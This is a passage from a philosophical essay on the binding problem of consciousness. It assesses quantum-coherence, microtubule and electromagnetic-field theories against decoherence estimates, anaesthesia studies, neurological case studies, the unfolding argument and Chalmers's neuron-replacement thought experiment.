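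He has also proposed a test. Researchers would grow a network of living neurons in a dish, train it to recognise several inputs, and record which neurons fire together for each one. They would then look for interference at timescales below a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). There are three possible results:

- **No interference.** Theories in which large superpositions collapse by themselves predict this.
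- **Interference that involves irrelevant neurons.** The superpositions would exist but would be noise.
- **Interference that involves exactly the neurons that fire together for the recognised object.** Pearce predicts this result, and he accepts that either of the others would refute him.

Nobody can carry out the test yet. By 2019 physicists had demonstrated interference with molecules of up to about 2,000 atoms, but a neuron has roughly 10¹⁴ atoms and must stay warm and wet. Even the predicted result would not show that the superposition was an experience, since a network in a dish cannot report one. The result might also have an ordinary explanation, because the neurons that fire are the ones whose ions are moving.

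The conjecture has a conceptual difficulty. A superposition combines alternatives, such as firing and resting, but an experience of a red square combines contents that are all present. If the "red" neuron and the "square" neuron both definitely fire, each has its own quantum state, and no quantum effect joins them. If they are in a superposition of both firing and both resting, it is unclear why this should feel like a red square rather than something between a red square and nothing. Pearce admits that we don't know how to read the qualities of experience off a quantum state.

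### How long could such a state last?

The best-known objection is that the quantum states would not last long enough to matter. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly a neuron would decohere if it were in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick. In the superposition, each of these ions would be both inside and outside. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. A lone ion would undergo such a collision within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision with any one of them would end the superposition, so it would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

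Tegmark also considered microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that act as scaffolding inside cells. Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think that quantum computation in these tubes produces consciousness. In their theory, a superposition of the tubes' proteins collapses by itself once the alternatives differ enough in their gravity, and each collapse is a moment of experience. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied to Tegmark, estimating that the superpositions last much longer than he had calculated.

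| Process | Approximate time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence of a firing and resting neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, or up to 10⁻¹ with ordered water |
| A neuron fires | 10⁻³ |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

Hagan and colleagues object that Tegmark analysed the wrong model. He assumed that an electrical disturbance was in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In the Penrose–Hameroff theory, a protein is in two slightly different shapes, and its atomic nuclei need to move only by about their own width. Tegmark's formula makes the time the quantum state lasts inversely proportional to this distance, so the shorter distance alone makes that time about ten million times longer. The longest estimates also assume that the cell's energy supply and a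 surrounding gel keep the nearby water ordered. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that Hagan and colleagues' reply contains a mistake about temperature.

None of this helps Pearce, because Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely. It gives the microtubule theory only limited help, because a microtubule lies inside one neuron, whereas the neurons that respond to red and to square may be far apart. On the theory's own figures, a state that lasts half a second before it collapses would involve about a thousand neurons, and it would have to stay coherent across their membranes and the gaps between them. Tegmark argues that any quantum system in the brain will decohere as soon as it interacts with ordinary neurons, however well isolated it was before.

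The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper that borrows Tegmark's title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). Stapp's theory of how thoughts influence the brain relies on decoherence, so fast decoherence does not refute it. But for the same reason, the theory does not offer a long-lived coherent state that could unify an experience.

Pearce accepts that the timescale looks wrong by at least twelve orders of magnitude. In his conversation with Vinding, he answers that his argument is about what quantum states are in themselves, not how fast they change. If experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical, even the briefest superposition feels like something. He concedes that the obvious answer is that it feels like nothing at all, and that if this is right, his whole view is false. To explain why the superpositions would be orderly instead of random,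 he appeals to a kind of natural selection in which those that better resist decoherence survive, but he says he can't work this out himself.

This answers the complaint that no experience could be so short, but it leaves a physical problem. Light travels 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, much less than the width of a typical neuron. Two neurons cannot come to share a quantum state in that time, so the state would have to form through slower interactions while collisions keep destroying it. Tegmark says such superpositions decohere even while they are forming. A sound that seems to last a tenth of a second would also span 10¹⁴ femtoseconds, and something would have to join those moments into one experience.

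Decoherence is also a matter of degree. In Tegmark's equations, the coherence remaining after time *t* is proportional to e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the decoherence time. About 0.005% remains after ten decoherence times, and the amount never reaches zero. Pearce agrees that decoherence is never complete and says that the whole universe has the unity of a single quantum state, yet he denies that the universe is a mind. He therefore needs some level of coherence at which one subject becomes many, so QRI's objection to explaining unity by amounts of communication also applies to amounts of coherence.

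### Is a vibrating string one thing?

Tegmark doubts that the unity needs this kind of explanation. A guitar string's note is a property of the whole string rather than of any one point. A physicist can describe the string by the position of every point or by the strength of each of its modes of vibration. In the second description, a single number represents a vibration spread along the whole string. He thinks thoughts are similar but more complicated patterns in the brain, and concludes that "there is no binding problem".

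Tegmark uses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of ocean waves, which we perceive as objects although the water only bobs up and down. In a response on the website of his organisation, BLTC Research, Pearce objects that this example assumes an observer who already experiences a whole ocean.

He is right that the example does not explain that observer, and the change of description also proves too much. We can describe two lamps with brightnesses *x* and *y* by their total, *x* + *y*, and their difference, *x* − *y*. Neither number belongs to a single lamp, but nobody would infer that the lamps share an experience. The same reasoning would unify any two memory cells in a computer. A functionalist may accept that if the cells also have the right effects on each other, but then those effects explain the unity, rather than the change of variables.

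### Microtubules and anaesthesia

The microtubule theory makes a prediction that biologists can test now. If anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should make an animal harder to anaesthetise.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with eight male rats. They placed each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and timed how long it took until the rat could not get up within 30 seconds of being turned on its back. They repeated this over many sessions before and after injecting epothilone B. The people taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug. After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 109), and seven of the eight were slower.

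Every session with the drug came after every session without it, which is the experiment's weak point. Rats may become used to isoflurane, and four rats that never had the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, although over a longer period. Khan and colleagues estimated that repeated exposure could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds. A group given dummy injections on the same schedule throughout would have shown how much of the slowing the drug caused.

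Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory, describes a later study in mice as a dramatic confirmation. The review *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports a broad replication with other drugs that act on microtubules, though it calls the rat result only "initial support" for the theory's prediction.

But isoflurane has other targets. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* gives the usual account, that isoflurane mainly strengthens the effect of GABA-A receptors, through which neurons inhibit one another. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* traces part of the effect to a different protein, and describes mice bred so that isoflurane could not activate it. These mechanisms can operate alongside one that involves microtubules, and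 none of them requires a coherent quantum state. Microtubules carry materials around the neuron and help to regulate its firing, so a drug that stabilises them could change an animal's response to anaesthetics by classical means.

Other experiments come closer to measuring something quantum. When light excites one part of a microtubule's protein, the energy can move to neighbouring parts. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, which favours a quantum theory, this energy travelled an average of 6.6 nanometres in microtubules in solution, 5.8 with isoflurane and 5.6 with another anaesthetic, etomidate. Each protein unit of a microtubule is about 8 nanometres long, so even without an anaesthetic the energy moved less than the length of one unit. A state shared by neurons in different parts of the brain would have to extend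 much further.

The critical review describes a better test, in which researchers would compare many anaesthetics at several doses to see whether the drugs that cause unconsciousness at lower doses also suppress quantum signals in microtubules at lower doses. So far, only a computer model has shown such a match. Even a perfect match would concern consciousness in general and reveal little about binding, because anaesthesia removes colours, sounds and their unity all at once. Evidence about binding would have to come from something that separated a person's experiences without removing them.

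### The brain's electromagnetic field

The other candidate is the brain's electromagnetic field, which has the advantage that nobody doubts it exists. When a neuron is active, ions flow into it in some places and out in others, and the current returns through the fluid around the cell. This produces an electric field outside the neuron and a much weaker magnetic one. The fields of neighbouring neurons add up, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the combined electric field.

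Synchrony greatly increases this total. If a million neurons each contribute one unit of field but rise and fall at random times, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about √1,000,000 = 1,000 units. If they all rise and fall together, the total is 1,000,000 units.

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden's theory of consciousness holds that information in individual neurons is unconscious until their joint electromagnetic field unites it. *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems* (Jones, 2016) defends and develops this theory. Suppose you look at some leaves and suddenly notice a camouflaged grasshopper. On this theory, attention has made the relevant neurons fire in synchrony, which has strengthened their field, and the field binds their information into a conscious perception of the insect.

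Jones thinks an electromagnetic field can unify colour and shape because it reaches across both of their neural pathways, which are largely separate and lack systematic connections to each other. The field acts extremely quickly, though not instantly as McFadden claims, since light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres. Jones adds that a field is continuous, as a patch of colour appears to be, whereas neurons are separate. This last point seems weak, since a representation of something smooth need not be smooth itself.

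Like Pearce, Jones holds that physics does not settle what physical things are like in themselves, so a pain could be what the field that instruments detect is like in itself. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have also favoured electromagnetic theories, which they find promising because a field is a single physical thing and does not have to be built out of separate neurons.

Electric fields can alter how neurons fire. This matters because a field that only reflected the neurons' activity could not affect what anyone does or says. Jones cites experiments from 2010 and 2011 in which external electric fields changed the rhythm of neurons and made them synchronise. In the 2011 study, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that weak fields changed the timing of a neuron's firing, especially if the field varied slowly, even though they shifted the voltage across its membrane by less than half a millivolt,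 compared with about 100 millivolts when a neuron fires. The results make it plausible that the brain's own field influences its activity. They do not show that this influence has anything to do with experience, since one neuron can affect another through a field just as it can through a synapse.

Strong synchrony also occurs without consciousness, during some seizures and under anaesthesia, when the field should be strong too. Jones replies that such extreme synchrony disrupts the feedback that normal perception needs, so the field has no properly processed information to bind. If so, a strong, widespread field is not enough for consciousness, which also depends on what the neurons are doing.

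Pearce denies that electromagnetic fields as such are minds. But when Vinding asked him why a *synchronised* field would not be enough, he did not address the question, and instead gave the example of an incoherent light source, whose waves vary at random. A better objection would be that an ordinary electromagnetic field is completely described by its values at each point. Someone who knows the field in the left half of the brain and the field in the right half knows the whole field. The same is true of the temperature in a room, which also varies smoothly from place to place. The two neurons that share a quantum state are different, because separate descriptions of them leave something out. So if no collection of separate parts can have one experience, it is not obvious why a collection of field values can.

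### Where does one subject end?

A field theory also has to explain why each brain's field forms a single subject that doesn't extend beyond that brain. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Jones suggests that people have separate experiences because the field between their brains is too weak to unite them. The electric field of a small pair of opposite charges falls with the cube of the distance, so at one metre it is a millionth as strong as at one centimetre. But it is never zero, so the theory has to specify how weak the field must be before it no longer unites experiences.

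Split-brain patients make the problem harder, because the fields of their two hemispheres still overlap after surgery. A field theorist can reply that the surgery reduces coordination between the hemispheres and so changes the pattern of the field. In that case the pattern determines unity, and the theory has to specify which patterns produce it.

In 2023 Gómez-Emilsson and Percy proposed that the unity comes from the field's topology, meaning the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. If someone slowly twists a long balloon in the middle, it has one compartment until the sides meet, when it suddenly has two. An electromagnetic field might likewise form closed pockets with sharp boundaries, and each pocket could be a subject. This would avoid an arbitrary cut-off, because small changes in the field could suddenly split one pocket or merge two.

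A boundary of this kind could also have physical effects. For example, when magnetic field lines on the Sun break and rejoin, they release the energy of a solar flare. But the boundary must be the same for all observers, and observers moving past the brain at different speeds measure different mixtures of electric and magnetic field. So the proposal has to define its pockets by quantities on which all observers agree.

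Gómez-Emilsson and Percy presented this as a solution in principle, with a programme for testing it. Nobody has shown that a brain's field contains one large pocket that appears and disappears with consciousness. It may contain none, or thousands that constantly form and vanish, and the fields of household appliances might contain some too. The proposal also explains what separates subjects better than it explains why there is a subject at all. A sharp boundary is not enough to create one, since people in a sealed room do not share a mind.

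### Does a network have these properties because it is a network?

Even if one of these theories is true, the equation for a connectionist unit contains neither quantum amplitudes nor a field. Pearce calls quantum binding the "bedrock" beneath connectionist accounts of the brain, rather than a replacement for them. He also told Vinding that some networks of living neurons could suffer, but he considers "neural network" a misnomer for the silicon kind. So in his view, the pattern of connections does not determine whether a network can suffer.

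The same is true of fields. An engineer could build two chips with identical units and weights, but place the units further apart on one and shield its wires. The two chips would give the same outputs but have different fields. If a field theory is right, one might have a unified experience while the other does not, even though both implement the same network. A serial processor also has a field, and these theories do not rule out its field having the right form.

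A field that influences firing might seem to be part of the computation. In that case, a modeller can add its effect to the equation. If unit *i* affects unit *j* through a synapse of weight *w*ᵢⱼ and also, in a simple model, through the field with strength *k*ᵢⱼ, the total input is

*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ (*w*ᵢⱼ + *k*ᵢⱼ) *a*ᵢ.

This is another connectionist network with slightly different weights, and a Turing machine can run it. A more realistic model would need more complicated terms, but they too would describe only how the field changes firing. McFadden and Jones attribute the unity to the physical field itself, which the equation leaves out. Both candidates would therefore support the claim that some physical systems bind. An engineer who wanted to build such a system would have to design its quantum states or its field, whether or not it was a neural network.

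## Does phenomenal binding do any work that a program could not copy?

Pearce thinks that animals need phenomenal binding to survive. In his interview with Vinding, he calls it "immensely adaptive" and says that we would be helpless if we were only aggregates of 86 billion neurons, each with its own "pixel" of experience. He compares this condition with dreamless sleep, in which the brain still processes much information but the sleeper risks starving or being eaten. A waking person can see 22 football players or an advancing pride of lions all at once. Pearce names two exceptions. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion.

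The comparison with sleep does not isolate the effect of binding, because a brain in dreamless sleep also responds much less to sights and sounds and plans no movements. Those changes alone would leave an animal defenceless against lions. The two neurological conditions are more informative, because the patients are awake and much of their brain works normally.

### What the patients have lost

Simultanagnosia usually follows damage towards the back of the brain on both sides. *A world unglued* (Dalrymple, Barton and Kingstone, 2013) describes a patient who was watching an argument in a film when one character reeled across the room. Someone had apparently punched him, but she had never seen the other person. Another patient saw either a comb or a ruler, but not both.

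If a patient who sees the comb does not experience the ruler at all, there is no second experience to unite with the first, so these patients need not have lost the global unity of experience. Pearce's aggregate of neurons, by contrast, would have both experiences separately. Dalrymple and colleagues explain much of the disorder by a narrowed window of attention. Healthy people had similar trouble identifying a large letter made of small letters when they viewed it through an artificially small window. Their experience presumably contained less but was as unified as before.

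Functional binding is also impaired. One patient, RM, often combined the features of different objects. When shown a yellow square and a blue triangle, he might report a yellow triangle. He also did badly when he had to read a coloured word and ignore a white one. Yet he named the colour of a word faster if the word spelled that colour, which suggests that his brain had paired colours with words even though he could not report the pairs. Another patient, in *Seeing without a Scene*, got the colour and shape of an opaque yellow water pitcher right but combined them wrongly, saying it looked like a "pitcher of lemonade".

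Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, reviews evidence that some functional binding happens without awareness. Patients can join lines into shapes in parts of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Binding arbitrary pairs of features, such as a colour and a shape, seems to need attention. Treccani and colleagues asked a patient who was unaware of things on one side of space to respond to the colour of a central target while a second coloured item appeared beside it. Healthy people's reaction times depend on the combination of the second item's colour and position. On the patient's neglected side, colour and position affected reaction times independently, as if they belonged to two objects.

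This is probably the best clinical support for Pearce, because awareness and the ability to combine features failed together. However, it comes from one patient, and a loss of attention could explain both failures. The task is also easy for a program that keeps a table of objects.

Akinetopsia fits his claim less well. The woman whose tea looked frozen as she poured it is known as LM, and *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) summarises two decades of tests on her. She could not reliably judge movement faster than about 6 degrees of visual angle per second, but her colour vision, shape recognition and sense of distance were normal. She had lost one kind of content, and nothing suggests that the rest of her visual experience lost its unity.

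If seeing motion means experiencing successive positions together, then LM lost phenomenal binding across time. But the haemorrhage had also damaged an area that processes speed and direction (V5, or MT). Browne, Krabbendam and Blom (2025), in *Akinetopsia*, found 27 experimental cases in which researchers had briefly caused motion blindness by stimulating this area electrically or magnetically. A robot with a broken motion detector would overfill the cup too, even if it had never experienced anything.

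LM learned other ways to do everyday tasks. When pouring tea, she judged the distance between the tea and the rim and stopped when about a centimetre remained. To slice bread, she put the knife in position and cut without watching. In one test she took 26 seconds to write something with her eyes open and 4 seconds with them closed, because the moving pencil no longer disturbed her. Pearce says programmers can likewise use "workarounds" for a computer's inability to bind.

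To show that phenomenal binding itself is useful, researchers would need a patient who had lost it but kept all the information and functional binding that healthy people have. If she behaved normally, phenomenal binding would have made no difference to her behaviour. If she did not, researchers would still have to ask what kind of difference it had made.

### Three possibilities

A person's behaviour can be described as a function from everything that has reached her senses to what she does next. Suppose we could remove the unity of her experience and leave everything else as similar as possible. There are three possible results:

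- **Her behaviour changes in a computable way.** A program can then reproduce what unity contributed.
- **Her behaviour changes in an uncomputable way.** Physics must then contain an uncomputable process, and the brain must use it.
- **Her behaviour does not change.** Evolution could not then have selected unity for its effects, and unity does not cause our reports of it.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, draw a similar distinction among theories that only biological systems can be conscious. According to some, living tissue can process information in ways that machines cannot, which is testable. According to others, a machine could do the same processing but would still not be conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this second kind of theory, because the machine and the brain would produce the same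 reports.

The most plausible of the three possibilities is that phenomenal binding has a computable effect. Pearce can accept this, because a program could copy the behaviour without copying its cause. An old thermostat turns the heating on because a metal strip bends as it cools, whereas a digital one compares the measured temperature with a stored number. The bending is a real cause in the old thermostat, even though the digital one works without it. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of addition, which people need neurons to do and calculators do not. In the same way, phenomenal binding could be how brains link red to square, while computers use a table.

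This reply defends the usefulness of binding but gives up the claim that it lets a brain do what a program cannot. The same follows from Pearce's own thought experiment, in which he replaces the bits in a computer with pixels of experience. The program runs as before, so the machine is just as capable without a unified mind. Pearce adds that human minds can do things that no ordinary computer can, such as explore kinds of consciousness and find out why pleasure and pain matter. His theory does imply that computers cannot have these experiences, but if he means that they could never write what people write after having them, he needs binding to have an effect that no program could compute.

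There is no good evidence that phenomenal binding has an effect in brains that a program could not copy. Defenders of biology sometimes appeal to chaos, since a computer with finite precision cannot follow a chaotic brain exactly for long. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that tiny errors ruin a weather forecast for a particular day, yet computer models can still capture how hurricanes form and how fast they move. Likewise, a program that copied a woman's abilities would need only to respond as well as she does, even if it didn't say exactly what she would have said.

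If unity has no effects, it could still exist as a by-product. Evolution favoured hearts that pump blood, and the thumping sound came with them. But this third possibility contradicts Pearce's claim that binding is adaptive, and it undermines the reason for believing in unity. A woman who says she sees the square and the circle together would say so even if she had two separate experiences, so her report would be no evidence that she has a single unified one. Her own conviction would also be no evidence if it is a brain state that unity did not cause.

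Physicalists can object that the question already separates experience from the brain. If unity is a physical state, it has whatever effects that state has. *Could we perceive the world differently than we do?* (2026) makes this reply to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that the brain's activity leaves the mind no causal power of its own. The paper argues that conscious representations and the neural activity beneath them form a single functional entity, and that consciousness gives the brain a survey of its body and surroundings that combines several senses and makes deliberate, planned behaviour possible. It uses this to explain why we see the world the right way up and why objects seem to stay still when we move our eyes. It also cites disorders such as Anton syndrome, in which blind people insist that they can see, as evidence that behaviour suffers when conscious systems misrepresent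 the world.

An animal plausibly benefits from having one map of its surroundings instead of several. A person who hears a growl on the left and sees a lion on the left can act on both at once. But a robot that combined input from its microphones and cameras in one map would get the same benefit. If that benefit explains why evolution produced unified experience, a program could reproduce it, and we still don't know whether the robot's map comes with an experience.

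### Speed and economy

Pearce's talk of workarounds suggests another way to defend the claim that binding is special. Perhaps a program can do everything that binding does, but only with more time, energy or hardware. An animal cannot wait while its brain works out which stripes belong to the tiger, so phenomenal binding might have evolved even though slower methods existed. This is reading (b) of the original suggestion, that networks do the same things with fewer resources.

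QRI defends a version of this, holding that evolution recruited closed pockets in the brain's electromagnetic field as a form of nonstandard computation. It predicts that conscious and unconscious processing follow systematically different principles. For example, it considers language mostly unconscious, because we often become aware of a sentence only as we say it, and suggests that vivid visual detail comes from the field. But global workspace theory also predicts that conscious and unconscious processing differ, so finding a difference would not show that a field was responsible or that the conscious method used fewer resources.

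Evidence for an advantage would have to meet three conditions:

1. Researchers define a task precisely, such as finding the one combination of colour and shape that appears twice among 18 objects.
2. They compare a system that has phenomenal binding with one that does not, and give both the same time, energy and number of parts.
3. The first system does better, and its advantage disappears when they disrupt the unity of its experience but leave the rest of its processing alone.

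The last condition is the hardest to meet. Anaesthetics remove experience but also change how neurons communicate. Magnetic pulses over V5 remove the experience of motion by interfering with the neurons that detect it. In either case, the disrupted processing is enough to explain any fall in performance. A theory that identifies unity with a particular field or quantum state could help, because researchers would then know exactly what to disrupt.

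No well-known experiment meets all three conditions, and QRI does not propose one with matched resources. Some specialist literature may contain a relevant result, but ordinary comparisons of people with computers cannot replace such an experiment. People recognise a partly hidden animal using far less energy than many computers need, but this tells us little about unity because brains and computers differ in so many other ways. People are also very slow at some tasks that need conscious attention. Students in Goldfarb and Sabah's experiment took more than three seconds to do a letter-counting task that a phone could do in well under a millisecond.

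A theory of binding could also predict how large the advantage should be, as Shor did for quantum factoring. He derived his method's speed from the mathematics of quantum states before anyone had built a useful quantum computer. Neither Pearce nor QRI has derived a comparable result from the unity of an experience.

### Unfolding a loop

Feedback is a more familiar way to gain efficiency, and several theories also connect it with consciousness. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and people become aware of what they see when signals from higher areas return to lower ones. In integrated information theory (IIT), φ, the measure of consciousness, is zero for any purely feedforward network.

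Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, point out that a feedforward network can match the inputs and outputs of a network with loops. The ring of three units, in which each unit copies the one before it, shows how. To remove the loop, we give every step its own layer of three new units, and each unit copies the appropriate unit in the layer above:

```
layer 0    1 0 0
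layer 1    0 1 0
layer 2    0 0 1
layer 3    1 0 0
layer 4    0 1 0
```

Read one layer per step, the layered network reproduces the ring's activity exactly, although no signal ever returns to the unit that sent it. But it needs 1,001 layers, or 3,003 units, to cover a thousand steps and can't go past its last layer, whereas the ring can run forever with three units.

The same method would need a lot of hardware for a brain. With one unit for each of 10¹¹ neurons and a new layer every millisecond, a third of a second of activity would take about 3 × 10¹³ units, more than 300 times the number of neurons. A century would take about 3 × 10²³ units. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that even hundreds of milliseconds might need "supra-astronomical resources", which seems too high unless each neuron needs many units or much shorter time steps. Loops clearly save hardware, but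 a symbolic program can also have loops, so the saving does not distinguish networks from symbol manipulation.

Doerig and colleagues use the two networks to argue that theories like IIT are false or unscientific. Scientists learn about consciousness from people's reports, or from measurements checked against reports. The looped network and its feedforward copy would produce the same reports in every experiment. If both report a red square beside a blue circle, then by the usual standard both are conscious, and IIT is false. If a defender of IIT insists that the copy is unconscious whatever it reports, no report could count against the theory. Doerig and colleagues add that looped networks with the same behaviour can be built with as much φ as one likes.

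*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that an unconscious feedforward system could do anything a conscious one does, and that digital computers might in principle emulate every function of a conscious human without any comparable experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the disagreement over such copies as one about levels of description. The copy may be equivalent as an algorithm, but its physical parts do not constrain one another as the parts of a loop do.

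*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that the copies also match only while nobody interferes with their parts. Suppose unit B in the ring breaks after step 1 and stays off. The activity stops when it should next reach B, at step 4. Breaking only the B in layer 2 of the feedforward copy changes nothing, because that unit was off anyway and layer 4 has its own B. Doerig and colleagues can answer that they count electrodes and magnetic pulses as inputs, so a larger feedforward network could also copy the ring's responses to these. An experimenter can still find out which network has a loop by inspecting their wiring, but that does not show which one has an experience.

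*When philosophical nuance matters* objects that the argument considers function at too coarse a level, because functionalists also care about how a system is organised inside. But then the problem also applies to their theories. *Falsification and consciousness* argues that almost every current theory is vulnerable, because scientists infer experience from one kind of data, such as reports, and predict it from another, such as wiring. Whenever someone can change the data used for prediction without changing the data used for inference, the prediction no longer matches the inference. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives the example of a global workspace, which a giant lookup table could imitate. Anyone who defines the workspace purely by function needs a principled way to tell which inputs and outputs imply one, and nobody has developed it.

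The weakest premise is that measures of brain activity cannot count as independent evidence. Doctors already use such measures to judge whether patients who cannot speak are conscious. They learn which activity goes with reports in healthy people, then rely on that activity when reports are missing. This is sensible when the brains are similar. The feedforward copy is a harder case because it gives the right reports with the wrong wiring. In human brains, the right reports and the right wiring normally occur together, so we cannot use data from those brains to decide which to trust.

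Researchers studying phenomenal binding could test whether disrupting feedback in people changes what they report experiencing together, but they could not tell from behaviour whether a feedforward copy of a person had a unified experience. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that this is a particular problem for IIT, because it starts from introspection but allows a system with no such experience to make exactly the same claims. They conclude that anyone who accepts IIT can no longer trust the reports on which it is founded. Defenders of IIT could reply that they start from their own experience and not from reports, but they still have to explain why their published descriptions of it are accurate.

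### Replacing neurons with chips

In a 1995 paper, Chalmers approached the same problem from the opposite side by imagining a person's neurons being replaced one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves as before. If the final silicon brain has no experience, her experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually. Chalmers finds a sudden disappearance arbitrary. If it faded, at some stage she would have only a faint experience of a bright red square but still sincerely describe it as bright. He thinks it implausible that someone whose mind works normally could be so wrong about her own experience, and concludes that the same organisation produces the same experience.

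In a second version, a surgeon installs a silicon copy of part of a patient's brain beside the original, with a switch to change between them. If the copy produced a different experience, the patient's experience would change every time someone flipped the switch, yet she would never notice.

We can adapt both versions to binding. Suppose the woman sees the square and the circle in one experience at the start, and Pearce is right that the finished silicon brain is only an aggregate. If binding is all or nothing, replacing some one chip must turn one subject into many. This is less of a problem for Pearce or QRI than for someone who expects experience to fade, because Pearce and QRI already believe that minds have sharp boundaries. The switch is more of a problem for them, since the unity of her experience would come and go while she kept saying that she saw both shapes together. They could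 answer that noticing a change requires a change in the brain's processing, which the example rules out. So the argument depends on how far we think people can be wrong about their own experience.

Pearce and the field theorists reply more directly that the chips would not preserve her behaviour. Each chip copies only the synaptic signals that a neuron receives and sends. If neurons also influence one another through a shared field or quantum state, and binding affects behaviour through that influence, the chips would fail to copy it. After enough replacements, she might stop grouping features properly or say that her experience was no longer unified. Chalmers's argument would then fail, because it assumes that her behaviour stays the same.

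This is a good objection to swapping single neurons for chips that copy only their synapses. But Chalmers can ask for a better chip, one that also calculates the missing influence and delivers it to the neighbouring neurons. If separate chips cannot coordinate well enough, a surgeon could replace the whole region where binding occurs. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a patient with a chip in place of a brain region crucial for consciousness. If the region's effect on the rest of the brain is computable, and the chip is fast enough, she goes on reporting a unified experience. If no chip could reproduce the effect, the brain contains an uncomputable process, and there is no good evidence that it does.

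Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that nothing could support the claim that this patient's consciousness had changed. They compare her with a real blind patient who saw simple shapes or flashes when researchers stimulated electrodes in the visual part of the brain. The researchers knew this because the patient told them. Someone who thinks that only biological processing can be conscious would have to keep doubting such reports, however consistent, as implants took over more of the processing. The comparison is limited because the electrodes stimulated living neurons, which could have produced the experience themselves.

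Researchers could test whether binding has the kind of effects that Pearce's or QRI's argument requires by replacing some neurons in an animal, or in a network grown in a dish, with chips. The chips would copy the synaptic signals exactly but not the neurons' electromagnetic field. If the system could no longer group features, and recovered when the researchers restored the field, that would be evidence that the field contributes to functional binding. The researchers could then replace the field with a signal to each neuron, calculated by a program. If the system could still group features, the program would have copied the field's contribution to grouping.
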